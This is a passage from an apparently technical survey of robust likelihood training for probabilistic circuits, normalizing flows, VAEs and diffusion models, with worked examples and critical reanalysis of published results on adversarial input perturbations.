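Suppose each record is a single bit, 90% of the records are ones, and the adversary may flip a tenth of the records. The most damaging attack turns ones into zeros and leaves 80% ones, so the robust estimate of the probability of a one is 0.8. On clean data, this estimate has an NLL of 0.362 nats, compared with 0.325 for the ordinary estimate of 0.9. In the worst case, its NLL is 0.500, compared with 0.545 for the ordinary estimate. A robust discrete model is closer to uniform than the ordinary one, much as a robust Gaussian is wider.

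### Networks of sums and products

A 16-bit record has 65,536 possible values, and a 1,000-bit record has far too many to list a probability for each. A probabilistic circuit instead stores the distribution as a network with three types of node. An input node holds the distribution of one variable, a product node multiplies the probabilities from the nodes below it, and a sum node takes their weighted average. The top node gives the probability of the whole record.

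To keep the calculation exact, the branches of a product must cover separate variables, and the branches of a sum must cover the same variables. Setting a variable's input nodes to 1 then gives the probability of the remaining bits with no extra work. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that many neural generative models cannot answer such queries efficiently, though they capture complex distributions well. Models that can are called tractable, and *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2025) treats circuits as a general framework for them.

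A small circuit for three bits has one sum node over two products, A and B.

| Product | Weight | Bit 1 is one | Bit 2 is one | Bit 3 is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The record 111 has probability

$$0.6\cdot0.9\cdot0.8\cdot0.7+0.4\cdot0.2\cdot0.1\cdot0.4=0.3056.$$

The bits are independent within A and within B but not in the whole circuit, because a one in the first position makes A more likely, which makes a one in the second position more likely.

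### Finding the worst flip

An adversary who may flip one bit of 111 has three candidates and can compute the exact probability of each.

| Record | Probability | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 111, unchanged | 0.3056 | 1.185 |
| 011 | 0.0464 | 3.070 |
| 101 | 0.1044 | 2.260 |
| 110 | 0.1344 | 2.007 |

The worst choice is the first bit, which adds 1.885 nats.

For long records, one pass up the circuit and one pass down give the effect of every single-bit flip, which is quicker than trying each bit in turn. For example, with the second and third bits fixed at 1, the probability of the record is $0.336a+0.016b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that A and B give to the first bit. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$ this is 0.3056, and flipping the bit changes them to 0.1 and 0.8, which gives 0.0464. The probability is linear in the same way for every bit because each product contains one factor per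 variable, and the two passes compute all the coefficients.

Finding the worst combination of several flips is harder. A record of 1,000 bits has more than eight trillion versions with exactly five flips, so the adversary usually has to search greedily, choosing the most damaging flip at each step. This can fail even with three bits. The record 100 has probability 0.0756, and flipping any one bit makes it more probable. A greedy adversary who must flip two different bits goes first to 101 and then to 001, which has probability 0.1236 and is therefore more probable than the original record. Flipping the first two bits would have produced 010, the least probable record, with probability 0.0336.

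### Training against a bit-flip budget

*Robust learning of tractable probabilistic models* (Peddi, Rahman and Gogate, 2022) applies robust maximum likelihood to models of this kind. It assumes that the model's structure is given and the training data have no missing entries, which leaves only the weights and input probabilities to learn. The objective is the earlier min-max problem, with at most $\varepsilon$ flips per data point.

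If every training record is 111 and the adversary can flip at most one bit, it can produce 111, 011, 101 or 110. The circuit with the lowest worst-case NLL is a sum of four products that gives each of these records probability ¼, and its worst-case NLL is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Ordinary maximum likelihood puts all the probability on 111, so its worst-case NLL is infinite.

For realistic data, Peddi and colleagues construct sets of possible corruptions and run a gradient-based local search. As in the Gaussian case, such a search alternates, in outline, between finding damaging flips and adjusting the weights and input probabilities to make the flipped records more probable. They report that ordinary fits perform poorly on corrupted data and that maximizing the robust likelihood instead corrects this on benchmark data sets.

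Local search was enough for a Gaussian because that problem is convex, but fitting a circuit with sum nodes is not guaranteed to be convex. In the three-bit circuit, swapping A and B leaves the distribution unchanged, but averaging the parameters of the two versions makes both products identical and the bits independent. Local search can therefore stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

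Fixing the structure in advance is also risky, because corrupted data can suggest the wrong connections. *Distributionally Robust Structure Learning for Discrete Pairwise Markov Networks* (2022) addresses this problem for a different family of models, in which pairs of discrete variables interact directly. Its method predicts each variable from the others and minimizes the worst-case loss over distributions near the data, as measured by a transport distance or a divergence in the same family as KL. Its guarantees on how much data the method needs are close to the best possible.

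### Continuous data and weighted samples

Circuits can also describe continuous variables, for instance with Gaussian input nodes, but the adversary then has infinitely many positions to choose from. *Learning Distributionally Robust Tractable Probabilistic Models in Continuous Domains* (Dong, Amato and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robust problem can still be solved efficiently if the model gives exact log-likelihoods and is easy to fit to weighted data.

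The first condition lets the adversary compare the damage at different positions. The second matters because an adversary who picks a distribution need not treat all points alike. If the adversary puts weight $w_j$ on position $z_j$, the analyst's task is to minimize

$$-\sum_j w_j\log p_\theta(z_j),$$

which is ordinary maximum likelihood with weights. Take the five points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7 again, and let the adversary move half of the 7's weight to 9. The new sample has weights of 0.2 on the first four points and 0.1 each on 7 and 9. A Gaussian fitted to it has mean 1.2 and variance 12.76. In a circuit the same principle applies at every node, with sums of weights in place of counts of records.

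Dong and colleagues report significantly higher log-likelihoods on adversarial test sets for several real data sets. More surprisingly, the robust model sometimes also scored better on the uncorrupted test set. This fits the covariance experiments, in which a robust estimator did well on small unperturbed samples by limiting overfitting. When data are plentiful, robustness may still reduce performance on uncorrupted data.

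### Robustness without the training data

A hospital might share a fitted model but not the patient records behind it. Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PeTeR*, make an existing circuit robust without any data. Their method, whose name abbreviates "post-training robustification", treats the existing circuit $\hat P$ as the centre of a ball of distributions and looks for a circuit $P$ that scores well against the worst of them:

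$$\min_P\ \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{CW}(\hat P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[-\log P(x)].$$

All three circuits have the same structure and differ only in their parameters.

CW is the Circuit-Wasserstein distance, which Ciotinga and Choi introduced in *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits* (2024). Computing the true Wasserstein distance is intractable in general even when all the variables are independent. CW takes time proportional to the square of the circuit size, provided that the two circuits split up the variables in the same way. It works from the bottom up:

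- The distance between two input nodes is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. For a bit, this is the difference between the two probabilities of a one.
- The distance between two product nodes is the sum of the distances between matching branches. In the three-bit circuit, A and B are 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7 flips apart.
- For two sum nodes, the distance is the cheapest way of carrying one set of weights onto the other, when moving weight between two branches costs the distance between them. Changing the weights of A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 moves 0.1 of weight over 1.7 flips, so it costs 0.17.

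This procedure gives one transport plan, which may not be optimal, so CW can never be lower than the true Wasserstein distance, but it can be much higher. For example, suppose one circuit is an equal mixture of a bit that is always 0 and a bit that is always 1, and another is a mixture of two fair coins. Both circuits describe a fair coin, so the true distance is 0, but CW is 0.5 because matching either fixed bit to a fair coin moves half its probability to the other value. *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits* suggests matching the circuits only as wholes instead of node by node, which would tighten the bound.

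An adversary confined to CW distance 5 is therefore also within Wasserstein distance 5, but it cannot reach many of the distributions in that Wasserstein ball. The protected set is thus smaller than the nominal budget suggests, and requiring $Q$ to have the same structure as $\hat P$ shrinks it further. Protection also depends on how close $\hat P$, the centre of the ball, is to the true distribution. If they are 0.4 flips apart, even a full Wasserstein ball of radius 1 is guaranteed to cover only a further 0.6 flips of corruption.

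The algorithm plays the two circuits against each other:

1. Start $P$ and $Q$ as copies of $\hat P$.
2. Draw records from $Q$ and adjust $P$ slightly to make them more probable.
3. Adjust $Q$ several times to make its records less probable under $P$, charging a price $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from $\hat P$. After each adjustment, raise $\lambda$ if $Q$ lies outside the ball and lower it, though never below zero, if $Q$ lies inside.
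4. Repeat the second and third steps until the circuits settle.

The gradient of the distance penalty jumps as the weights change, which could make training unstable. Ciotinga and colleagues report that $Q$ still hardly ever left the ball.

In the third step, the adversary lowers $\log\mathbb{E}_Q[P]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log P]$, because no efficient method computes the latter exactly for most circuits, while the former can be computed exactly for circuits of matching structure. By Jensen's inequality, the substitute is at least as large as $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log P]$, but the two can rank choices of $Q$ differently. Suppose one $Q$ is split evenly between a record with probability 0.5 under $P$ and one with probability 0.001, while another $Q$ always produces a record with probability 0.1. The first has the higher NLL, 3.80 against 2.30 nats. The substitute objective is −1.38 for the first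 and −2.30 for the second, so the adversary picks the second, which does less damage. Averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm gives little weight to rare, very improbable records, which can dominate the NLL.

### The comparison on seven data sets

Ciotinga and colleagues compared PeTeR with ordinary maximum likelihood and the method of Peddi and colleagues on seven binary data sets of 16 to about 1,000 variables. Every model was a hidden Chow-Liu tree, a circuit that links variables in a tree through hidden ones. PeTeR's training started from the maximum likelihood fit. For each budget of one, three or five flips, they scored the models on the original test set, an attacked copy and ten randomly corrupted copies. They made the attacked copy by searching greedily for the flips that most lowered the maximum likelihood model's likelihood.

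The next table gives the results for NLTCS, a survey of disability among older Americans that has 16 yes-or-no items. The paper reports log-likelihoods, and the table reverses their sign.

| Flips | Test set | Ordinary | Peddi | PeTeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 6.09 | 9.36 | 6.79 |
| 1 | Attacked | 11.26 | 10.91 | 9.31 |
| 1 | Random | 8.41 | 10.13 | 8.04 |
| 3 | Clean | 6.09 | 10.34 | 7.79 |
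| 3 | Attacked | 18.43 | 11.14 | 11.56 |
| 3 | Random | 11.46 | 11.22 | 9.79 |
| 5 | Clean | 6.09 | 10.86 | 9.90 |
| 5 | Attacked | 23.02 | 10.61 | 11.75 |
| 5 | Random | 13.24 | 11.44 | 10.76 |

With one flip, PeTeR looks clearly better. It loses 0.70 nats on clean data, while the Peddi model loses 3.27, and it scores better on the attacked records than the Peddi model does on the clean ones. With five flips, the Peddi model scores better under attack. Results on the other data sets are mostly similar. Here are the five-flip results for these data sets.

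| Data set | Clean: ordinary | Clean: Peddi | Clean: PeTeR | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: Peddi | Attacked: PeTeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | 6.43 | 9.92 | 10.76 | 25.39 | 11.85 | 11.95 |
| Plants | 14.46 | 23.64 | 17.23 | 52.40 | 27.54 | 33.30 |
| Netflix | 57.59 | 60.10 | 59.21 | 72.17 | 65.32 | 66.48 |
| DNA | 79.97 | 85.85 | 84.23 | 117.82 | 98.24 | 96.08 |
| Movie | 52.81 | 59.34 | 56.09 | 96.75 | 78.24 | 79.51 |
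| BBC | 250.20 | 252.52 | 250.58 | 290.24 | 269.24 | 274.58 |

Under attack, PeTeR beats the Peddi model on six of the seven data sets with one flip, on three with three flips and only on DNA with five. That makes 10 wins in 21 comparisons, although Ciotinga and colleagues claim a majority. Their claim that PeTeR does consistently better on clean data is more accurate, with 19 wins in 21. They attribute the losses at larger budgets to the looseness of CW, since the attacked data may lie outside the ball that PeTeR guards against. This is plausible, but the substitute objective could also cause the losses by making the perturbations used in training too weak.

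### Attacks built for another model

A more basic flaw in the attacked test sets is that Ciotinga and colleagues chose every flip to hurt the ordinary model, then tested the two robust models on the same records. The results approximate a worst case for the ordinary model, but they only measure how well the attack transfers to the robust models.

The attack does not always find the worst case. The five-flip Peddi model on NLTCS has an NLL of 10.86 on clean data and 10.61 under attack, so the attack improved its score. A true worst-case NLL can never be lower than the clean one, because an adversary with a budget of five flips may also leave every record unchanged. Five random flips per record raised the same model's NLL to 11.44. Random flips increased the NLL more than the attack did in five of the 21 cases for the Peddi models, including all three budgets on Plants, and in two cases for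 PeTeR, both on Movie.

The flaw exaggerates the advantage of both robust methods over ordinary maximum likelihood. The gaps are much smaller under random flips, which by design favour no model. On NLTCS with five flips, PeTeR leads the ordinary model by 2.5 nats when the flips are random, compared with 11.3 when they are adversarial. The ordinary model beats PeTeR in six of the 21 comparisons with random flips, including all three on Netflix, though its lead on BBC is very small.

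It is less clear how the flaw affects the comparison between the two robust methods. PeTeR adjusts the ordinary circuit, so it probably keeps more of that circuit's weaknesses, and attacks on the ordinary model should transfer better to PeTeR. If so, the test was harder for PeTeR than for the Peddi model. Taking each model's worst score on any of the three test sets changes the winner only for Plants with three flips, and PeTeR then wins 11 of the 21 cases. These scores are still only lower bounds on the worst-case NLL. Running the greedy search against each model separately would be a much better test, and it takes little compute because the likelihoods are exact.

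A uniform model, which gives all 65,536 possible NLTCS records the same probability, has an NLL of $16\ln2=11.09$ however many bits an adversary flips. With three flips, the Peddi model scores 11.22 on the random test sets and PeTeR scores 11.56 on the attacked one. With five flips, the figures are 11.44 and 11.75. Both models therefore have a higher worst-case NLL than the uniform model, which learns nothing from the data. The same is true at five flips on MSNBC, which has 17 variables, but on the five larger data sets both do better than the uniform model.

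A circuit can represent the uniform distribution by setting every input probability to ½, so an exact solution to the min-max problem would have a worst-case NLL of at most 11.09 on its training data. The random flips on NLTCS all lie within the budget that the Peddi model trained against. Unless the training and test records differ substantially, the model's local search must have missed the best solution. PeTeR's scores do not support the same conclusion about its search, because the attacked records may lie outside its ball.

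## Training neural density models on perturbed data

A probabilistic circuit computes the exact probability of every record. Most density models for images are neural networks, which differ in how much of the likelihood they can compute. This difference affects both how an adversary attacks them and what a training method can guarantee.

### What each kind of model can compute

A normalizing flow draws a random vector $z$, usually from a standard Gaussian, and turns it into a data point $x=f(z)$ with an invertible network $f$. To score $x$, the model runs the network backwards to find $z$, then corrects for how much $f$ stretches space at that point:

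$$\log p_x(x)=\log p_z(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|.$$

In one dimension, a network that doubles every length halves the density, which adds $\ln 2$ to the NLL. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) explains that the designer of a flow has to keep $f$ invertible and the determinant quick to compute. The likelihood is then exact. If $f$ only stretches, rotates and shifts, the flow is an ordinary Gaussian.

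A variational autoencoder (VAE) also starts from a latent vector $z$, but its decoder network only gives the centre of a Gaussian from which $x$ is drawn. The likelihood of $x$ is then an integral over every possible $z$, which is too hard to compute. A second network, the encoder, proposes a Gaussian $q(z|x)$ over the values of $z$ that could have produced $x$, and this gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

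$$\log p(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs $x$ well from the proposed $z$. The second penalizes proposals far from $p(z)$, the distribution from which the model samples $z$. The negative ELBO is an upper bound on the NLL, and the bound is loose when the encoder's distribution over $z$ is far from the true posterior $p(z \mid x)$.

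A diffusion model adds Gaussian noise to the data in many small steps and trains a network to undo each step. Its usual training objective comes from a bound of the same kind. It also has a continuous version, in which a differential equation carries noise to data. *FlowGuard* (2026), which uses likelihoods to detect attempts to copy a security model, gives the formula for continuous flows of this type:

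$$\log p_1(x)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1\mathrm{tr}\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\Big)\,dt.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the velocity of the moving point, and the trace is the rate at which the motion expands volume. The integral replaces the log-determinant. Computing each point's likelihood requires solving the equation numerically, which is slow and makes the likelihood only as accurate as the solver.

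### The training loop

Adversarial training of a neural density model repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of data points and copy them.
2. Compute the gradient of the NLL with respect to each copy and move the copy a small step uphill. When the budget caps each coordinate separately, the usual step changes every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
3. Project the copy back into the budget. A coordinate that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ goes back to the limit.
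4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
5. Hold the copies still and adjust the model's parameters to lower their NLL.

The second to fourth steps are known as projected gradient descent (PGD), although here they perform gradient ascent. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still describes PGD as an approximate solution to the adversary's problem.

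PGD can fail to find the worst perturbation, as a small example shows. Let the model be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 4, and let a data point at 1 move by up to 3. The NLL increases to the right of the point, so PGD moves it to around 2, where the density between the two peaks is lowest. This adds 0.83 nats. The worst position is −2, which adds 1.52 nats, but PGD cannot reach it from 2 in small steps because the NLL would first have to decrease.

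PGD therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case NLL, and reducing that bound does not guarantee a lower worst case. More steps can make the attack much stronger. When Pope and colleagues attacked a RealNVP flow trained on photographs of faces, its average score was 14.3 after 10 steps and 24.9 after 50.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding the points fixed in the fifth step only if they are at their worst-case positions, which PGD may not have found. The NLL is also not convex in a neural network's parameters, so this problem, unlike the Gaussian one, can have many poor local solutions.

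### Flows trained on attacked images

Pope and colleagues ran this loop on flows in 2019, in what they believed was the first study of how robust likelihood-based generative models are. They trained separate Glow models on ordinary images, on attacked images, and on batches split evenly between the two, a method they call hybrid adversarial training. During training, the attacker took 10 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. During testing, it took 32 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 40 on LSUN Bedroom.

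Their scores are in bits per dimension, which is the NLL in bits divided by the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a score of 3.4 is about 10,400 bits for the whole image. A model that treats all 256 levels of every pixel value as equally likely scores 8, however an attacker changes the image within the pixel range.

| Budget | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: hybrid | CIFAR-10: attacked only | LSUN: ordinary | LSUN: hybrid | LSUN: attacked only |
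|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 5.9 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 35.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 32 | – | – | – | 36.4 | 8.1 | 7.7 |

Changing each pixel value by two levels is enough to make the ordinary model score worse than the uniform model on both data sets. Both robust models stay well below 8 at the perturbation budget they were trained for. On LSUN, they still score better than the uniform model at twice that budget, and the hybrid model scores worse than the uniform model only at four times that budget.

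The figure of 2.0 million shows that the ordinary model breaks down completely, but its exact size is not very meaningful. If the latent Gaussian alone accounted for it, a typical coordinate of $z$ would lie about 1,700 standard deviations from its mean. Pope and colleagues report that scores on CIFAR-10 varied between evaluations at budgets of 8 and above, but hardly varied at smaller budgets. The largest value they saw was $10^{16}$, and a single image with that score among the 10,000 test images would raise the average to $10^{12}$. They traced some of the randomness to noise that Glow adds when it computes a likelihood and to the random starting values of some of its matrices. Computing the determinants by a different method improved numerical stability.

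Training on attacked images alone does not produce a good estimate of the clean density. Pope and colleagues drew samples from a model trained this way and scored them with the ordinary model. The samples scored like images attacked about as strongly as those used in training. The model had learned the distribution of perturbed images.

### Why mixing works

Hybrid training performs almost as well under attack as training on attacked images only, and it avoids most of the decline in performance on clean images. On CIFAR-10, that decline is 0.2 bits per dimension with hybrid training and 1.3 with attacked images only. Pope and colleagues offer no theory for this, and they note that the same method is known to fail for classifiers.

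A simple bound explains why it can succeed for density models. Let $p_A$ be a model that scores well on clean images and $p_B$ one that scores well under attack, and average their densities:

$$p=\tfrac12p_A+\tfrac12p_B\quad\Rightarrow\quad-\log_2p(x)\ \le\ \min\{-\log_2p_A(x),\,-\log_2p_B(x)\}+1.$$

At every point, the mixture is at most one bit per image worse than the better of the two models, so the bound also holds for attacks designed against the mixture. For a CIFAR-10 image, one bit is 0.0003 bits per dimension. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore have nearly the best clean NLL and nearly the best worst-case NLL at once. Training on attacked images alone does not favor this solution, because the training loss does not measure clean NLL. Adding clean images to the batch makes the loss favor it.

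The same one-bit increase in loss matters much more for a classifier, because guessing uniformly among ten labels gives a loss of only 3.3 bits per image. This may be why mixing works less well for classifiers.

The bound also suggests that hybrid Glow falls well short of what is possible. Its clean score is 0.2 bits per dimension above the ordinary model's, or about 600 bits per image, compared with one bit per image in the bound. A single flow can only approximate a mixture, and training has to find that approximation.

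In low dimensions, mixing is more of a compromise. For the earlier ten-dimensional Gaussian with a budget of 1, the ordinary variance is 1 and the robust variance is 1.717. Fitting one Gaussian to equal numbers of clean and attacked points gives a variance of 1.358. Compared with the ordinary fit, this mixed fit raises the clean NLL by 0.21 nats and lowers the worst-case NLL by 0.73, while the fully robust fit raises the clean NLL by 0.61 and lowers the worst-case NLL by 0.88. Mixing achieves about five sixths of the robust fit's worst-case improvement with about a third of its increase in clean NLL, because each NLL changes slowly near the variance that minimizes it.

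The hybrid model is the more sensitive of the two robust models. At a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, an attack adds 2.3 bits per dimension to its score, compared with 1.1 for the model trained only on attacked images. Nearly half of the 2.3-bit increase comes from the first level of change per pixel value, which raises the score from 3.6 to 4.7. This pattern would be expected from a density with a sharp peak over the clean images and a broad one around them. The hybrid model's higher sensitivity comes almost entirely from its better clean score, so it is not a drawback for someone who wants low NLL.

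Glow and RealNVP are old designs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* lists more flexible ones, including flows built from splines and flows with random sampling blocks, and *FlowGuard* uses a continuous flow. The figures for Glow may not hold for these models. But even a perfect model of photographs would probably be sensitive to small perturbations, so better design alone should not remove the problem. The problem also matters for current uses such as *FlowGuard*, which flags a query when its likelihood falls below the range of legitimate queries. Anyone able to perturb legitimate queries slightly might be able to set off false alarms.

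### A certified bound for variational autoencoders

PGD approaches the worst case from below. Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, bound it from the other side. For a VAE and a budget on each pixel value, they compute a number $\underline{\mathcal L}(x)$ that satisfies

$$\underline{\mathcal L}(x)\ \le\ \mathcal L(x+\delta)\ \le\ \log p(x+\delta)$$

for every allowed $\delta$, where $\mathcal L$ is the ELBO. The number is a floor under the log-likelihood of every perturbed version of the image, including versions that no attack has found. Training then raises this floor instead of the ELBO itself.

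The method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose a unit computes $2v_1-3v_2$, with $v_1=0.5$, $v_2=0.2$ and a budget of 0.1. The smallest possible output uses the lowest $v_1$ and the highest $v_2$, and the largest does the reverse:

$$2(0.4)-3(0.3)=-0.1,\qquad 2(0.6)-3(0.1)=0.9.$$

If an activation function never decreases, applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns this range into 0 to 0.9. The ranges pass layer by layer through the encoder, then the random draw of $z$, then the decoder.

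The last step in computing the floor is to find the largest possible value of each penalty in the ELBO. Each penalty is a sum of convex functions of one variable, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. Suppose one latent coordinate has a mean between −0.5 and 1 and a variance between 0.5 and 2. Its contribution to the KL term is $\frac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1)$, which is largest at mean 1 and variance 2, where it equals about 0.65. The reconstruction penalty for each pixel is largest when the input is at one end of its range and the decoder's output is at the opposite end of its own range.

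The paper's printed formula for the floor adds the smallest squared reconstruction error, but it should subtract the largest. The printed algorithm also evaluates the encoder only at two versions of the image, one with every pixel lowered and one with every pixel raised. In the example above, this would give outputs of 0.5 and 0.3 and miss most of the range from −0.1 to 0.9. These lines of the algorithm are probably shorthand, because the text describes propagation through every layer, which is valid.

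Condessa and Kolter tested small convolutional VAEs with 50 latent coordinates on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The next table gives their results with the sign reversed, so each figure is an upper bound on an NLL and lower is better. The budget is a fraction of the pixel range, and each certified figure applies to the budget in its row.

| Training budget | MNIST: clean | MNIST: certified worst case | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified worst case |
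|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.36 | 28.36 | 76.13 | 76.13 |
| 0.01 | 32.35 | 36.06 | 92.74 | 111.55 |
| 0.02 | 33.97 | 39.21 | 97.39 | 132.14 |
| 0.05 | 36.78 | 44.39 | 105.17 | 193.91 |
| 0.1 | 43.41 | 54.49 | 138.55 | 296.52 |

They also attacked ten MNIST digits with PGD at a budget of 0.1. The attack raised the ordinary VAE's score from 28.28 to 113.97, and the score of the model trained at 0.01 from 31.10 to 59.08. The model trained at 0.01 did slightly worse on clean digits, but its score rose about two thirds less under attack, even though the attack was ten times larger than its training budget. The score of the model trained at 0.1 rose from 41.31 to 50.06.

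For that last model, the attack added 8.8, while the certificate allows an average increase of 11.1 across the test set, so it seems fairly tight on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, it allows an increase of 158, enough to more than double the clean figure. Interval bounds become loose because they don't track how quantities depend on one another. If two units both compute $v$, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow it to range from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$.

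The samples show what the guarantee costs. Digits from the more robust models are less sharp, and the CIFAR-10 samples degenerate into blurs.

The attack results are harder to interpret than those for flows, because the attacker lowers the ELBO rather than the likelihood itself. It can do this by making the image improbable or by confusing the encoder, which only loosens the bound. Part of the ordinary VAE's jump to 113.97 may come from this loosening. The certificate avoids this ambiguity because a lower bound on the ELBO is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood. However, the certified number still contains some error, because the average over random draws of $z$ has no closed form and is estimated by sampling.

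Other certificates for VAEs cover a different quantity. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) bounds how far a perturbation can move the reconstruction. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $a$ and the encoder's mean by at most $b$, and the encoder has a fixed vector of standard deviations $\sigma$, then the reconstructions of a clean and a perturbed image lie within distance $r$ of each other with probability at least

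$$1-\frac{a^2\big(b^2\|\delta\|^2+4\|\sigma\|^2\big)}{r^2}.$$

With $a=b=1$, $\|\delta\|=1$, $\|\sigma\|=0.5$ and $r=4$, the probability is at least 87.5%. This guarantee is useful when the goal is stable reconstruction, but it does not bound the NLL.

### Perturbing the noisy states of a diffusion model

Attacking a diffusion model's exact likelihood would require differentiating through the numerical solution of an equation at every step. *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) instead perturbs the noisy images inside the model, which takes less computation, and does so for a different reason.

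During training, the network receives real images with noise added. During sampling, it receives its own output from the previous step, which is slightly wrong, and the errors can accumulate. Wang and colleagues treat this mismatch as the adversary. They start from the sum of the negative log-likelihoods of the noisy states at all steps and bound each one by a KL divergence between the correct denoising step and the learned one. They then take the worst case of each divergence over all input distributions within KL divergence $\eta_0$ of the true one. If every worst-case term is at most $\eta_0$, and the starting noise distribution is also within $\eta_0$ of the correct one, the KL divergence between the data and the model's final output is at most $\eta_0$, so the errors do not add up from step to step.

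This objective is not practical to compute, so they replace it with adversarial training. A noisy state is $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,u$, where $x_0$ is the clean image, $u$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise accumulates. The network $u_\theta$ has to predict the noise, and the new objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\Big\|u_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-u-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big\|^2.$$

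The last term adjusts the target to match the perturbed input. For example, a single pixel with $x_0=1$, $u=0.5$ and $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ has $x_t=0.8+0.3=1.1$. A perturbation of 0.12 moves $x_t$ to 1.22 and raises the target from 0.5 to 0.7. If the network predicts 0.7, removing the noise gives the clean value, $(1.22-0.6\cdot0.7)/0.8=1$. If it still predicts 0.5, the result is 1.15.

The link between the likelihood bound and this objective is weaker than the equivalence claimed in the paper. According to its theorem, some particular perturbation turns noise prediction into the worst-case problem. The training objective instead uses the worst perturbation in a small ball, because the particular one probably lies inside. The stated lower bound on that probability is $1-\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\eta}$, which is negative when $\eta$ is below $2(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, so it guarantees nothing for a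 small budget and a very noisy state. The likelihood bound is better read as the motivation for the method.

To save time, Wang and colleagues use one gradient computation at each step of the attack to update both the perturbation and the model. This was 2.6 times as fast as PGD with three steps and gave similar results. Each attack starts from no perturbation, so in the algorithm as printed, the first of every three or five updates uses an unperturbed state, which makes the method also a kind of hybrid training. The perturbations are tiny. On CIFAR-10, each attack step has length 0.1, while the noise in a fully noisy image has length about 55.

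They measured the result by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real images. The table compares their method with ordinary further training of the same starting model, for different numbers of sampling steps. IDDPM and DDIM are two ways of sampling.

| Data and sampler | Training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
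|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM | ordinary | 36.91 | 21.94 | 4.34 | 3.02 |
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM | adversarial | 37.15 | 15.88 | 3.34 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | ordinary | 29.30 | 12.06 | 4.15 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | adversarial | 26.38 | 9.30 | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM | ordinary | 78.87 | 27.82 | 5.26 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM | adversarial | 45.65 | 19.18 | 4.01 | 3.16 |

The gains are often largest with few sampling steps, where the mismatch should be worst. Some of the gains do not require adversarial perturbations. An earlier method that adds random Gaussian noise to the inputs reached 3.42 on CIFAR-10 with IDDPM at 50 steps, almost matching the 3.34 from adversarial training. It did slightly better than adversarial training on ImageNet at 50 and 200 steps, but was usually much worse with few steps.

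The method does not directly serve either of the two aims. The adversary simulates the model's own sampling errors and the training images are clean, so the experiments do not test whether the model can learn a clean density from perturbed data. FID does not measure likelihood, and a model can produce better images without assigning a lower NLL to clean or perturbed ones.

Two papers by another group come closer to the second aim. In classification, adversarial training teaches a model to give the same output when the input is perturbed. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) argue in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model instead needs equivariance, meaning that its output should shift with the input, as the target does in the pixel example. The later version, *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2026), is about models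 that have to work with noisy or corrupted data. The method adds random or adversarial perturbations during training. Briglia and colleagues report that the resulting models tolerate heavy corruption and outliers, memorize less of the training data and resist iterative attacks. Some of their tests use data from known distributions, so they can measure the error directly, which gives stronger evidence about the clean density than image quality alone.

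### Energy-based models

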